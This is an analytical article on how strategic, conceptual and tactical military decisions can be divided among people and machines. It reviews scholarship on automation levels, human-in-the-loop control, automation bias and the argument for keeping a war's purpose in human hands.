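# Human, Human-Machine and Machine-Only Decision-Making in Military Strategy

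## Strategic decisions and the three ways to divide them

Military decision-making covers what a war is for, how armed force is to serve that purpose, and what particular units and weapons do when they meet an opponent. For most of history people made all of these decisions, using maps, ledgers and later computers to store information. Software now also helps with the decisions themselves. In the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, the Maven Smart System helped to generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*. Palantir built the system, which runs Anthropic's language model Claude.

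Writers disagree about how high-level a decision such systems should be involved in. Planning a campaign is a higher-level decision than picking targets, and deciding what would count as winning is higher still. Some writers want to keep machines out of the higher decisions, others want them as partners, and a few expect any armed force that keeps people in the process to lose. They often misunderstand one another because they use "strategic" and "the machine decides" to mean different things.

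### Strategy and the levels of war

Vestner (2021), in *Military Operations and Artificial Intelligence*, places military strategy between the political and military realms and describes it as, in essence, a plan that connects an end goal with the ways to achieve it. An article in Military Strategy Magazine divides strategy into three legs: policy ends, strategic ways and military means. Arthur Lykke, an instructor at the US Army War College, popularised this framework among officers. Another article in the magazine points out that Lykke meant ends, ways and means as questions to ask, but later users tended to treat them as variables in an equation. This matters for automation because a computer can solve an equation once someone supplies the values, but the question of whether an aim still justifies the sacrifices it requires has to be asked again whenever those sacrifices change.

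Armed forces also divide their activity into strategic, operational and tactical levels of war. Wilton (2012), in *strategic v. tactical*, a post to a linguists' mailing list, quotes the official US definitions of the first two. At the strategic level, a nation, often with allies, determines its security objectives, then develops and uses national resources to reach them. At the operational level, commanders plan, conduct and sustain campaigns and major operations within a theatre. The US Army course text *LEVELS OF WAR* describes the tactical level as the techniques that win battles and engagements, generally carried out by a corps (a formation of several divisions) or a smaller unit.

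The middle level, the operational, is a recent addition. LeFever (2020), in *Levels of Failure*, traces it to the 1982 edition of the US Army manual FM 100-5, which introduced it to tie tactical actions to military strategic objectives. LeFever, then a major at the Marine Corps staff college, argues that people have since stretched the model to explain how tactics relate to national policy, which it does badly because strategy now extends well beyond the military domain. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, still finds the operational level useful as a link to tactics and to the other state and non-state actors in a conflict. *Distinctions Between the Levels of War*, which is Army teaching material, puts tactics and strategy at opposite ends of a spectrum, with no precise line between them.

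### Purpose, concept and employment

The levels sort decisions by scale and by headquarters. Sorting them by the kind of problem they solve is more useful for considering what a machine might do, and most decisions fall under three functions. *Purpose-setting* is deciding what a war or operation is for, what losses and expense are acceptable, and when it should stop. *Concept generation* is devising how military force should achieve that purpose. *Tactical employment* is deciding how particular forces and weapons act in contact with an opponent.

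A hypothetical case illustrates the three. A rival power blockades an island, and the island's larger ally wants to reopen sea access without widening the war. Purpose-setting produces that aim and its limit, and a fuller version would also state what losses the government will accept. The government's staff then develops three concepts: escort merchant convoys through the blockade, impose a counter-blockade on the rival's own trade, or negotiate under pressure while a fleet waits offshore. If the government chooses convoys and a drone approaches one of the escorts, a person or a machine must decide whether the ship fires, which is a decision about tactical employment.

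Decisions about purpose, concept and employment can each be made at more than one level, so they do not correspond one-to-one to the strategic, operational and tactical levels. A campaign needs its own purpose and concept, and so does a single engagement. The escort captain's purpose is to get the merchant ships through, which can conflict with the government's wish to keep the war small. The captain also needs at least a rough concept of where the escorts sail and which threats each of them covers. A president who orders one named ship to turn back is making a decision about tactical employment from the top of the strategic level.

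Writing on military AI often treats the two schemes as one. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024), for instance, defines strategic autonomy by long-term goals, overall mission objectives, coordination and the allocation of resources. That definition covers both choosing missions and dividing tankers and escorts among them, although someone could let a machine do the second and still refuse to let it do the first.

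Vestner reports a related argument that tactical applications generally make decisions by rule, whereas operational and strategic decisions often depend on values. In the drone example, applying a rule such as "fire on any unidentified drone inside five kilometres" requires no weighing of values. But whoever chose five kilometres over two made a value judgment, weighing the safety of the crew against the risk of escalation, meaning a rise in the intensity or scope of the conflict.

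### Command and the decision loop

Decisions reach ships and soldiers through command and control (C2). *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (Hinote, 2024) defines C2 as the authority and direction that a commander exercises over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. In practice it includes the staff, procedures and communications that make this possible. Because communications fail in war, many Western forces practise mission command, in which the commander issues a short statement of purpose and desired end state, called the commander's intent, and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. If jamming cuts the escort off from its fleet, the captain still knows what the convoy is for and what the government hopes to avoid. Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, thinks the weak point is that a written order conveys so little. Commanders express their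 intent in general terms, and subordinates cannot always ask what they meant.

The best-known model of how a decision is made inside a headquarters or ship is the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by the American strategist John Boyd. On the escort, the radar return is the observation. Orientation means interpreting it, using what kind of drone it looks like, what the rival did the night before and how the rival would interpret a shot. The captain then decides and acts, and the loop starts again with observing the result. Boyd gave orientation particular weight, and Johnson, in an article on AI in command, treats it as the step where perception, emotion and mental shortcuts enter. Two officers with the same radar picture can orient differently and so make different decisions.

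Military readers have mostly taken Boyd to mean that the side that knows and acts faster gains the advantage. White (2026), in *UNTYING THE OODA LOOP*, argues that the pursuit of speed is now breaking up Boyd's loop. In White's account, automated systems first merge observing and orienting into a single act of recognition. The final stage is "predict-act", in which an algorithm forecasts an event and triggers a response as soon as its confidence passes a set threshold. White compares this to an arrow that flies one way, because it lacks the feedback that lets a loop correct itself. Commanders would then make their decisions before the fight, by setting thresholds, testing the algorithms and installing automatic circuit-breakers.

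White is describing threats that move faster than human judgment, and the drone is a fair example. Choosing between convoys and negotiation, however, takes days or weeks. It also depends on how one particular government will react to something it has not faced before, so there is little to base a confidence score on.

### Three arrangements

People and machines can divide any of these decisions in three ways. In *human-only* decision-making, people frame the problem, devise the options and choose, while machines only carry, store or display information. In *human-machine* decision-making, a machine influences how the situation is understood, which options are considered or how they are ranked, but a person still makes a choice that can change the outcome. In *machine-only* decision-making, a machine selects and starts the action without a person making a choice between its assessment and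 the action, though people set its goals and limits beforehand.

| | Human-only | Human-machine | Machine-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose-setting** | Ministers debate the aim and settle on reopening sea access without a wider war | Software estimates the cost and length of a war for each possible aim, and ministers choose | Software replaces the aim during the war, for example with the destruction of the rival's fleet |
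| **Concept generation** | Staff officers devise and compare convoys, counter-blockade and negotiation | Software drafts or ranks the concepts, and the commander picks, amends or rejects them | Software selects the counter-blockade and sends the ships their orders |
| **Tactical employment** | The captain reads the radar and decides whether to fire | A system classifies the drone and recommends firing, and the captain approves or refuses | The ship's defences fire on any object that meets criteria the crew entered before sailing |

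This grid is a way to sort arguments, not doctrine, though its parts are familiar. RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* contrasts teaming with an organisation's "traditional human-only operating model", and *Beyond Linear Planning* describes traditional military planning as dependent solely on human cognition. At the machine-only end, Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, distinguishes leaders who take ideas from AI but make most choices themselves from leaders who hand strategic decisions over to it. Mazarr doubts that any government will ever hand them over completely, and worries more about a drift in that direction.

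A real force would fall in different columns of the table for different rows. Hinote comes close to saying this in a list of ten hypotheses about command. The list starts from the tasks that machines do better than people, which is one of several theories of how to allocate work. On this list, humans decide whether to go to war, whether to use lethal force in general and under what rules of engagement, and whether to stop early. Humans and machines select a strategy or tactic together. Machines identify targets and match weapons to them, but a human can veto their choices. Hinote offers these hypotheses as guesses and expects some to prove wrong, but they follow the rows of the table fairly closely, with the human share largest at the top.

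If people always set a machine's goals beforehand, the top right cell covers only machines that set purposes beneath a broader human purpose, or replace an aim that has come to look unreachable. Few people argue for that. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, makes about as strong a claim for machines as anyone, arguing that once AI matches people at every cognitive task, it will entirely control at least the decisive early engagements, and that a military that insists on human approval or supervision will lose. Yet Lacey leaves the commander's intent to people. The serious argument for machine-only decisions concerns the two lower rows, and it is much better developed for the bottom one.

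### In, on and out of the loop

Most public debate uses different terms, which describe a person's position relative to a loop like Boyd's. Zweibelson (2023), in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, sets out three modes. With a human *in the loop*, the machine takes no significant action until a person guides or approves it. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts while a person monitors it, or pauses when something meets criteria that require human involvement. Zweibelson's example is an air-defence system that engages incoming rockets at once but leaves the decision to an operator if an object as large as an aircraft enters the airspace. With the human *out of the loop*, the system runs without operator intervention. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons, as Vestner summarises it, drew a similar distinction between semi-autonomous, human-supervised autonomous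 and autonomous systems.

Human-in-the-loop control corresponds to the human-machine arrangement, and human-out-of-the-loop control to the machine-only one. Human-on-the-loop control can be either, depending on whether the human has enough time to intervene. With forty seconds and a clear display, the escort's captain can choose whether to stop the ship's guns, and that choice can change the outcome. If a missile arrives three seconds after detection, the captain still has the stop button but no real chance to decide whether to use it, so the decision is machine-only regardless of its label in the manual.

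Delay is another source of confusion, because people can make a decision long before a machine carries it out. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) gives the example of a guided torpedo, which, when it strikes, only executes a decision that people made at launch. A spectrum runs from there to machines that make the decision themselves, and automated air defences are further along it than the torpedo. War on the Rocks describes them as completing engagements without human intervention, though only in a narrow envelope and against parameters that a person set in advance. The torpedo's crew decides more beforehand, because it chooses a particular ship. An air-defence crew chooses only a description of a target and the machine finds whatever fits it, so this report counts automated air defence as machine-only tactical employment.

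### Decisions as processes

All the loop terms focus on the moment before the act. One argument against this focus is that a decision is the output of a process, and a system that takes part in the process shapes the output even if a person has the final word (E-International Relations, 2022). US Army and Marine Corps planning already shapes decisions in this way without any AI. Planners identify decision points, moments in an operation when they expect the commander to have to make a key choice, and list the available courses of action for each one. A course of action is a candidate plan that states who does what, where, when and with which support. Planners record the triggering events in a decision support matrix, which is in effect a spreadsheet. When events meet the criteria, the matching decision is already in the plan.

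In the blockade, the plan might be to switch to the counter-blockade if two convoys in a row lose ships. The admiral formally makes that switch, but whoever judges that the criterion is met has made a good part of the decision, and whoever wrote the criterion has made another part. Applying the criterion can require judgment, for example about whether the second convoy "lost" a ship that reached port damaged and sank at the quay. In Hinote's list, machines alone recognize changed conditions and suggest new strategies, and people share only in adopting those strategies.

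The list of options can matter even more. Suppose planning software scores each concept by the tonnage it lands on the island in the first month. Negotiation lands nothing for weeks, so it ranks last, and it disappears if the screen shows only the best two concepts. The admiral carefully weighs convoys against a counter-blockade and picks convoys. A person was in the loop throughout, but the choice of measure had already removed the only concept that involved no shooting. RUSI describes a general form of this risk, in which an organisation that uses AI for high-level choices tends to express them as data and favour what it can count. The choice of what the system monitors has a similar effect. Software that tracks every ship in the strait but none of the messages between the two foreign ministries gives a detailed picture of the fleet and no information about the diplomacy.

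CSIS has published a warning that the line between machine prediction and human judgment will blur into a continuum. That is likely, and it makes pressing an approval button poor evidence that a person made the decision. Better evidence would be that the admiral had the time and information to overrule the ranking and could have put negotiation back on the list.

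## The case for keeping strategy in human hands

Writers who would keep strategy in human hands argue that war is a contest between opponents who think, react and hide their intentions, so records of earlier wars are a poor guide to the next one. Strategists must decide what matters, and a machine has no values of its own to decide by. They must also make sense of events that have no close precedent. People do this by drawing on experience, culture and feeling, and they lose the ability if they don't use it. On this view, a government should leave the purpose of a war and the main concept for fighting it to people, even if it automates lower-level decisions.

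Hardly anyone who argues for keeping strategy in human hands wants humans alone to make every decision in a force. Some would automate supply, some would automate much of tactics, and some would let software help with planning. They agree most that humans should decide what purposes the force serves.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) use economic reasoning in *Prediction and Judgment* to argue that machine learning has made statistical prediction easier and so raised the value of the good data and clear judgment that prediction needs. Both may be lacking in war, so they expect armed forces that rely on AI to depend more on people.

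Goldfarb and Lindsay, in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as the identity of a blur on a radar screen. Judgment means assigning a value to each possible outcome. As prediction becomes easier, the demand for judgment increases, because somebody has to say why each new prediction matters.

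In the blockade example, suppose software estimates a 30 per cent chance that the rival attacks and stops a convoy. If V is the value of getting the convoy through and L is the harm of a clash, sailing is worthwhile when 0.7 × V exceeds 0.3 × L, so V must be more than about 43 per cent of L. Better software might lower the estimate to 25 per cent, and V would then only have to exceed a third of L. Ministers would still have to set V and L themselves, by weighing hunger on the island against the loss of a frigate.

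People can sometimes do this weighing in advance by specifying which action should follow each prediction. A machine can then handle thousands of cases without further human judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, but others, such as diabetes and depression, require a doctor to decide what suits each patient. They sort military tasks by how much data exists and how hard the judgment is.

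| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

Military operations tend to fall in the bottom right cell, which Lindsay has since explained in terms of institutions. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) traces the success of commercial AI to favourable institutional conditions that war may lack. *The More Dismal Science* (2024) adds that commerce relies on currencies, contracts and courts, while states at war have no authority above them. The enemy also has a strong incentive to spoil the data. If a machine becomes good at one problem, a clever opponent will present it with another, by using tactics absent from its training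 data or choosing targets that cause moral controversy.

Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude from this that junior personnel in armed forces must also exercise judgment, assessing whether the data behind a prediction are reliable and what the politics of the situation allow. Adversaries also gain a reason to attack judgment, through disinformation or by splitting an alliance. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think wars with AI may be longer and less decisive, whereas many commentators expect them to be faster.

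The table shows two scholars' expectations, and its boundaries can move. It places planning in the cell shared by humans and machines, so it doesn't support excluding machines from concept generation. The economic argument also holds only if machines remain unable to supply judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote in 2020 that recent progress amounted to better prediction and had not brought machines closer to automating the human mind. A reader who thinks this has changed can accept their economics but reject their forecast.

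### Reasoning without precedent

Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that decisions in war depend on abductive logic, that machine learning works by inductive logic, and that no amount of data or computing power will turn one into the other. Induction draws general patterns from past cases. TechTalks' *Abductive inference* explains that a model trained on relevant examples finds patterns that link inputs to outputs. Abduction, which the American scientist Charles Sanders Peirce introduced in the nineteenth century, is reasoning from an observation to its best explanation.

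If a rival's patrol boats left a strait one morning, a model trained on earlier standoffs might show that withdrawals usually came before talks. An officer would ask what caused this withdrawal, which could be an offer to negotiate, a fuel shortage, bad weather or a minefield laid overnight. If the boats left by an oddly winding route, the minefield would be the best explanation, even if no earlier standoff involved one.

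Hunter and Bowen apply this to tactical as well as strategic command, and they fault other sceptics for crediting machines with tactical skill. One of their examples is a simulated dogfight in 2020 in which a program beat a human F-16 pilot. Like Goldfarb and Lindsay, they doubt that the result proved much, because the program had adapted so closely to complex opponents that a simpler threat fooled it.

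The tactical half of this claim is hard to sustain in full, because automated air defences already complete engagements within narrow limits. The strategic half relies on inferring what a system can do from how engineers build it. A program that learned from past text by induction might still produce a good list of explanations for the missing patrol boats, and rank the minefield first. Researchers would have to test whether it does so reliably, since its training method does not settle the question. Hunter and Bowen also treat general AI as science fiction, with no known research programme that could lead to it. If that is wrong, their conclusion should be that machines cannot make such decisions yet, rather than that they never will.

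Shaheer Ahmad restated the argument in April 2026 in The Forge, an Australian Defence Department publication, citing the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. Ahmad writes that both sides departed from their established patterns and for the first time fired surface-to-surface missiles and sent attack drones at each other's military infrastructure. The fighting is a good example of how past behaviour can mislead anyone who extrapolates from it, but human analysts extrapolate too. It would support the case for human strategists only if people had understood it better than a machine did.

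### Payne's line between tactics and strategy

Kenneth Payne, who simulated crises between AI models in 2026, gave machines much more credit in his book *I, Warbot* (2021). Salisbury (2021), reviewing the book in *Warbots*, says Payne thinks militaries should use AI in tactics, where it adds value, and not in strategy. Machines can spot tanks in satellite images and direct weapons at targets faster than people can.

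Payne bases the distinction on three kinds of creativity that the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden identified. Exploratory creativity is finding new possibilities within a known set of rules, and machines far outperform people at it. Combinatorial creativity is joining ideas in new ways. Payne thinks machines that appear to do this are only searching through options that people had overlooked. Transformational creativity is changing the rules of the search, which Payne holds that machines cannot do. In the blockade, a machine might explore thousands of convoy routes. A transformational move would be to stop treating the island's supply as a shipping problem and offer the rival something it wants more than the blockade.

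Part of the support for this view is out of date. In Salisbury's account, machine intelligence is narrow, so a program built for chess is useless for Go. That fairly described many game-playing programs, but a single language model can now write code, translate and draft a plan without being rebuilt for each task. This breadth does not prove transformational creativity, and Payne's point about strategy could still be right, but it needs better support than the narrowness of chess programs.

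Payne's own rules for armed machines also blur the distinction, because one of them requires a machine to understand its commander's intentions and work creatively to achieve them. A machine that could do that for a platoon would be generating concepts on a small scale, and Payne would need to explain why it could not do so on a larger one. Payne is undecided about mixed teams of people and machines. A thought experiment in the book, the "Universal Schelling Machine", leaves open whether the people would trust their machine partner too much or too little, and whether an enemy would treat such a team as it treats a human one.

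### Orientation, friction and the trained eye

In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) goes further than Payne or Goldfarb and Lindsay and denies that AI can reliably even complement people in understanding a strategic situation. The argument depends on orientation, a step in the OODA loop that Boyd particularly emphasized. Boyd thought that orientation arises from genetic heritage, cultural traditions, earlier experience and unfolding circumstances, and that it shapes what a person notices. Johnson infers that a machine without a culture or life experience can collect observations but cannot give them the meaning a commander needs.

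Johnson's view conflicts with that of Goldfarb and Lindsay, who match orientation to prediction and expect machines to take over much of it. They place human judgment at the next step, decision. If Johnson is right, a commander who relies on a machine to interpret the situation has already given up the most important part of the work, even if the commander then decides freely what to do.

Johnson lists questions that no amount of skill at games prepares a machine to answer: which national interests justify sacrificing soldiers, when to sue for peace, and when restraint achieves more than coercion. There have also been too few nuclear crises for a machine to learn from, so it would have to train on simulations of how an adversary might behave. Johnson also warns that limiting automation to tactics would not contain these problems, because tactical acts have strategic effects.

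Boyd's loop is a weak basis for arguing that strategy should stay in human hands. Johnson reports that critics find the loop untestable and of little use above the level of air combat, and answers that Boyd meant it as an analogy for how commanders adapt, not as a tested model. But an analogy can show why orientation matters to people without establishing that nothing else could perform the same function.

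The older source for this argument is *On War*, an unfinished book by the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz, published in 1832. Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the accidents, delays, fatigue and misunderstandings that make even simple things difficult in war. For example, a convoy plan may look easy on a chart, but then one ship's engine fails, a signal arrives garbled, and a tired watch officer misreads the tide. Clausewitz also stressed that the opponent in war reacts, so a commander cannot calculate the result of a move the way an engineer calculates the load on a bridge.

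Software could reduce some friction by sorting information faster, but it also creates new friction. Goldfarb and Lindsay describe military personnel struggling to connect systems, negotiate access to data and fix faulty configurations. Johnson adds that tools meant to clear the fog of war can make matters worse in an organisation whose members already disagree about its aims.

Clausewitz's answer to friction was the commander's trained eye, or *coup d'œil*. This is the ability to quickly grasp the essential truth of a confused situation, which others would see only after long study or not at all. It depends more on the mind than on eyesight, and it is partly talent, but experience and education develop it.

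The reliability of commanders' quick insight is uncertain, because historians have studied the generals whose insight proved right more than those who felt just as sure and lost their armies. Friction also makes prediction hard for both people and machines, so it favours people only to the extent that trained people cope with it better.

### How the skill might wear away

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) make a new version of the argument in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, published in the Defence Horizon Journal in November 2026. They accept that machines may sometimes give better operational advice than people, but worry about how taking that advice for years will affect commanders. If *coup d'œil* grows through repeated independent judgment, commanders who leave the judging to a system lose the practice they need to develop it.

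They describe three ways this happens. One is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Another is what they call algorithmic monoculture, in which every headquarters uses similar models, so fewer people see a situation differently enough to notice a deception. The last is "delegated infopolitik", their term for political choices that designers build into a system, where commanders cannot see them. The planning software in the blockade example, which scored concepts by tonnage and so dropped negotiation, would be a case of this.

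An article in War on the Rocks describes what safety researchers call the "ironies of automation". Organisations usually automate basic analysis and leave the hardest cases to people. But analysts learn to handle hard cases by working through basic ones, so automation leaves the people supervising it with less experience just as supervision becomes harder. A staff officer who has never compared three plans by hand may not notice when software does it badly.

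Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that, in a perfect world, handing technical detail to machines would free people for higher-level choices, including compliance with the law of war. Officers might then practise strategy more, but that depends on how they use the time.

Relying on machines could plausibly erode operators' skill, but evidence that they defer to a machine in a given decision would not show that it does. To show that, researchers would have to follow officers with and without AI support for years, then test both groups without it. Strategic skill would be the hardest to measure because few people direct a war, and those who do rarely direct several. The argument is more convincing for staff work, which officers do often enough to learn from.

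Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want commanders to record the reasoning behind their decisions, staffs to practise challenging the machine's output, and headquarters to keep non-digital methods ready. They do not ask armed forces to give up AI, and their measures would protect human skill within human-machine decision-making.

### The 1983 false alarm

The standard example used to argue for keeping strategy in human hands is Stanislav Petrov. In September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its system reported that the United States had launched a few missiles. He treated the report as a false alarm, which it was. According to the Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, he questioned the system because a real American attack would have involved a massive salvo.

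Petrov's case fits the theories well. He looked for the best explanation of an odd warning, using knowledge of American strategy that the warning did not contain. An automatic system that passed every alert straight to the missile forces would have had no such check.

Petrov, however, was deciding whether to believe a sensor, not making strategy. A computer supplied the alert and a person assessed it, so the decision was human-machine. The case is therefore evidence against machine-only decisions in nuclear warning, but it gives no reason to keep machines out of the process. Petrov's reasoning was also simple enough to write down as a rule to distrust any alert that shows only a few missiles. Both the rule and his reasoning would have failed against an enemy who opened with a small strike.

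Luck also played a part. The Stanley Center acknowledges that another officer might well have trusted the system and reported an attack. It credits Petrov with averting catastrophe, but his superiors might also have doubted such a report, and nobody can know what they would have done.

### The record of human strategists

People are often bad at strategy, and this is the most damaging objection to leaving it to humans alone. They misjudge opponents, grow tired, and persuade themselves that a failing plan is about to work. Lindsay cites the US military's failure to win decisively in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, despite its advanced technology, as a warning that better machines do not guarantee victory. The same wars can also support the objection to human-only strategy, because people chose the wars' aims and kept to them for years.

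Johnson defends human judgment but accepts that intuition produces biases and blind spots, and claims only that experience, emotion and culture give people a reasonable chance of clear political and ethical judgment. Johnson also discusses a project by NATO and Johns Hopkins University to build a digital assistant that would help decide which casualties to treat first. The assistant might save lives by reducing errors caused by stress and fatigue, though critics ask whom the algorithm would put first and who would answer for a death.

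They reply that machines do not remove human error from strategy. In *Delegating strategic decision-making to machines*, Johnson argues that decision-support tools will be destabilising if defence planners treat them as a cure for human fallibility. In 1979, for example, the Soviet KGB turned to a computer model called VRYAN to warn of an American nuclear strike. Salisbury reports that the model processed more than 40,000 metrics, but officials still had to choose what to measure, so its results could reflect their fears while appearing precise. Salisbury doubts that VRYAN brought the world close to war, but thinks it shows how readily policymakers rely on systems they do not understand.

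Human mistakes also vary from one adviser to the next, which gives a cabinet some chance of catching them in debate. If every adviser consults the same model, they may all make the same mistake. This weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it. Cabinet members have shared illusions without consulting a model, and a machine has no career to protect, so it might produce a criticism that nobody in the room will voice. Tests could compare people and machines at concept generation by giving them the same problems. Purpose-setting has no agreed score, because people who disagree about what a war is worth will also disagree about which answer was right.

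### What machines cannot do and what they should not do

Many of these arguments concern ability, claiming that machines lack data on rare events and cannot reason to the best explanation, change the terms of a problem, or orient themselves as people do. Each of these claims could prove false as systems improve. Another article in War on the Rocks already assumes that AI is becoming more strategically astute, and predicts that commanders will find its best ideas the hardest to understand. An article in Military Strategy Magazine describes speculation that commanders will carry out valid strategies they cannot understand, but points out that such claims depend on language models being suitable for military planning.

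Other arguments concern authority, and would hold even if machines improved. Lindsay calls deciding what is worth killing and dying for the pinnacle of judgment in national security, and says AI cannot make that judgment. The word "cannot" is misleading, because a language model can state that an island is worth five thousand lives. The difficulty is that the people whose lives are at stake never gave it the right to decide. In the bargaining model of war that Lindsay uses, two states weigh a settlement against what they would lose by fighting, and each state's goals are set outside the bargaining model. A machine with more computing power would find better ways to achieve those goals, but would not show whose goals should count.

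Lindsay mixes the two kinds of argument when telling Georgia Tech that war calls for human sense-making and for moral, ethical and intellectual decisions. A machine might one day make better sense of a battlefield than any general, but the public could still insist that elected people decide whether to fight, partly so that someone can be held legally responsible for the decision.

The argument from authority is strong for setting a war's purpose but applies less to the decisions below that level. A government that has set its aim and limits might let a machine choose convoy routes without giving up any decision about what the war is worth. It is less clear whether a machine could choose between convoys and a counter-blockade, because each carries its own risk of a wider war, and weighing those risks means reconsidering the war's purpose.

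The argument from authority does not rule out machine advice either. Ministers who read a machine's casualty estimates before choosing an aim keep their authority, even though their decision is human-machine rather than human-only. To exclude even the estimates, advocates of human-only strategy have to show either that machine advice distorts how leaders see a situation or that relying on it weakens their own judgment.

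## The case for human-machine teaming

Most armed forces that publish a view on military AI want people and machines to work as a team. The argument is that people and machines have different strengths, so a well-designed team should outperform either alone. This idea was part of the United States' third offset strategy, a Defense Department effort to stay ahead of rivals through technology. *Your Grandfather's Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Macak and Jensen, 2017) describes how the strategy presented several kinds of human-machine collaboration as forms of "centaur". The image comes from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who used "centaur warfighting" for teams in which a human head directs a powerful mechanical body.

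Similarly, British defence thinking in 2024 placed decisions on a continuum from human-only to fully autonomous and treated more teaming as inevitable and desirable. The right point on that continuum depends on the time available, the stakes, the law, the quality of the information and how much people trust the machine. Trust tends to grow as a machine proves accurate, and autonomy grows with it, so a team could move towards full autonomy without anyone deciding that it should.

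Different strengths do not guarantee a better team. Suppose the escort ship's software correctly labels 80 of 100 contacts as hostile or harmless, and the captain alone would get 70 right. If the captain overrules 15 of the software's labels and 10 of those were wrong, the team gets 85 right (80 + 10 − 5). If the captain picks the 15 at random, only about 3 will have been wrong, and the team gets about 71 right. With two possible labels, overruling helps only when more than half of the overruled labels were wrong. The team therefore needs people who can tell when the machine is likely to be wrong, and automation bias makes this harder.

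### Dividing the work

The oldest method for designing a human-machine team is to compare people and machines task by task. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that listed what each did better. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly and precisely, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once. A designer could then give each task to whichever did it better. Hinote's hypotheses about command start from the same kind of comparison.

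Parts of the list are out of date. Machines now recognise many patterns better than people do, and Hunter and Bowen think machine learning performs induction, which Fitts assigned to people. A larger problem is that the method treats tasks as separate from one another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, start from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An officer who no longer plots ships by hand has to monitor the automatic plot, judge whether it is working and notice what is missing from it.

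In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who studied remotely controlled undersea vehicles at MIT, proposed a scale of ten levels of automation instead of a choice between person and machine. The table shows the best-known version of the scale, with its levels matched to human, human-machine and machine-only decision-making.

| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Human-only |
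| 2–4 | Offers a full set of options, narrows it to a few, or suggests one | Human-machine |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Human-machine |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless a person vetoes it within a set time | Human-machine if the time is long enough to decide, otherwise machine-only |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request, or only when its program calls for it | Machine-only |
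| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to people | Machine-only |

The scale became so influential that Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously people took it. However, it has only one dimension, so every gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. Parasuraman and his colleagues therefore divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. On the escort, the radar might acquire information with no human help and software might classify the drone automatically. The system could then stop at level 4 and only suggest firing, but the gun would aim itself once the captain gave the order.

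Parasuraman and colleagues propose that designers choose the levels by first considering how automation affects people's workload, situational awareness, complacency and skills, then how reliable it is and how much harm a wrong decision would do. By these criteria, a navy could reasonably automate the radar fully and leave the firing decision to the captain. But a low level of automation at the decision stage does not protect the captain from earlier errors. If the software has labelled an airliner as a drone, the captain will be deciding whether to fire based on a false identification.

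The division of tasks between person and machine can also change during the work. *Human automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) traces the development of adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between the two as conditions change. The escort's software might take over sorting contacts when the watch is overloaded and return the task on a quiet night, which would also keep the crew in practice.

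The warning that automation leaves people the hardest cases and less practice at handling them comes from "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She was writing about industrial control, where operators also had to monitor the automatic system. People do this poorly because their attention to a display on which little happens fades within about half an hour.

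Bainbridge also noticed that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more factors than a person can, the person cannot check the decision by repeating the calculation. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Experience gives factory operators some idea of what an acceptable result looks like, but a campaign plan might look acceptable until the enemy reacts to it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training people to intervene.

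These theories mostly concern one operator and one system, whereas a headquarters contains many of both. David Alberts, a leading American theorist of C2, describes organisations along three dimensions: who may decide what (the *allocation of decision rights*), who deals directly with whom (*patterns of interaction*) and who knows what (the *distribution of information*). A traditional hierarchy reserves decisions for a few people, passes communication up and down the chain of command, and restricts information. At the opposite extreme, units share what they know, coordinate directly and decide for themselves.

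Software can change a force along one dimension without changing it along the others. A system that shows every escort captain the full picture of the strait distributes information more widely. If it also lets the captains arrange mutual cover without going through the flagship, it changes the pattern of interaction. Neither change gives a captain the right to alter the convoy's route, and the admiral could use the same data to direct every ship personally. The designs below differ mainly in how they allocate decision rights between people and machines.

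### When the machine proposes and a person chooses

*Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), a paper by US Army researchers, proposes a design in which software drafts plans and people revise and select them. The aim is a partnership that outperforms both people and AI working alone. Planners currently develop, analyse and compare courses of action largely in sequence. The envisioned planning software would do all three at once and continue as new information arrived.

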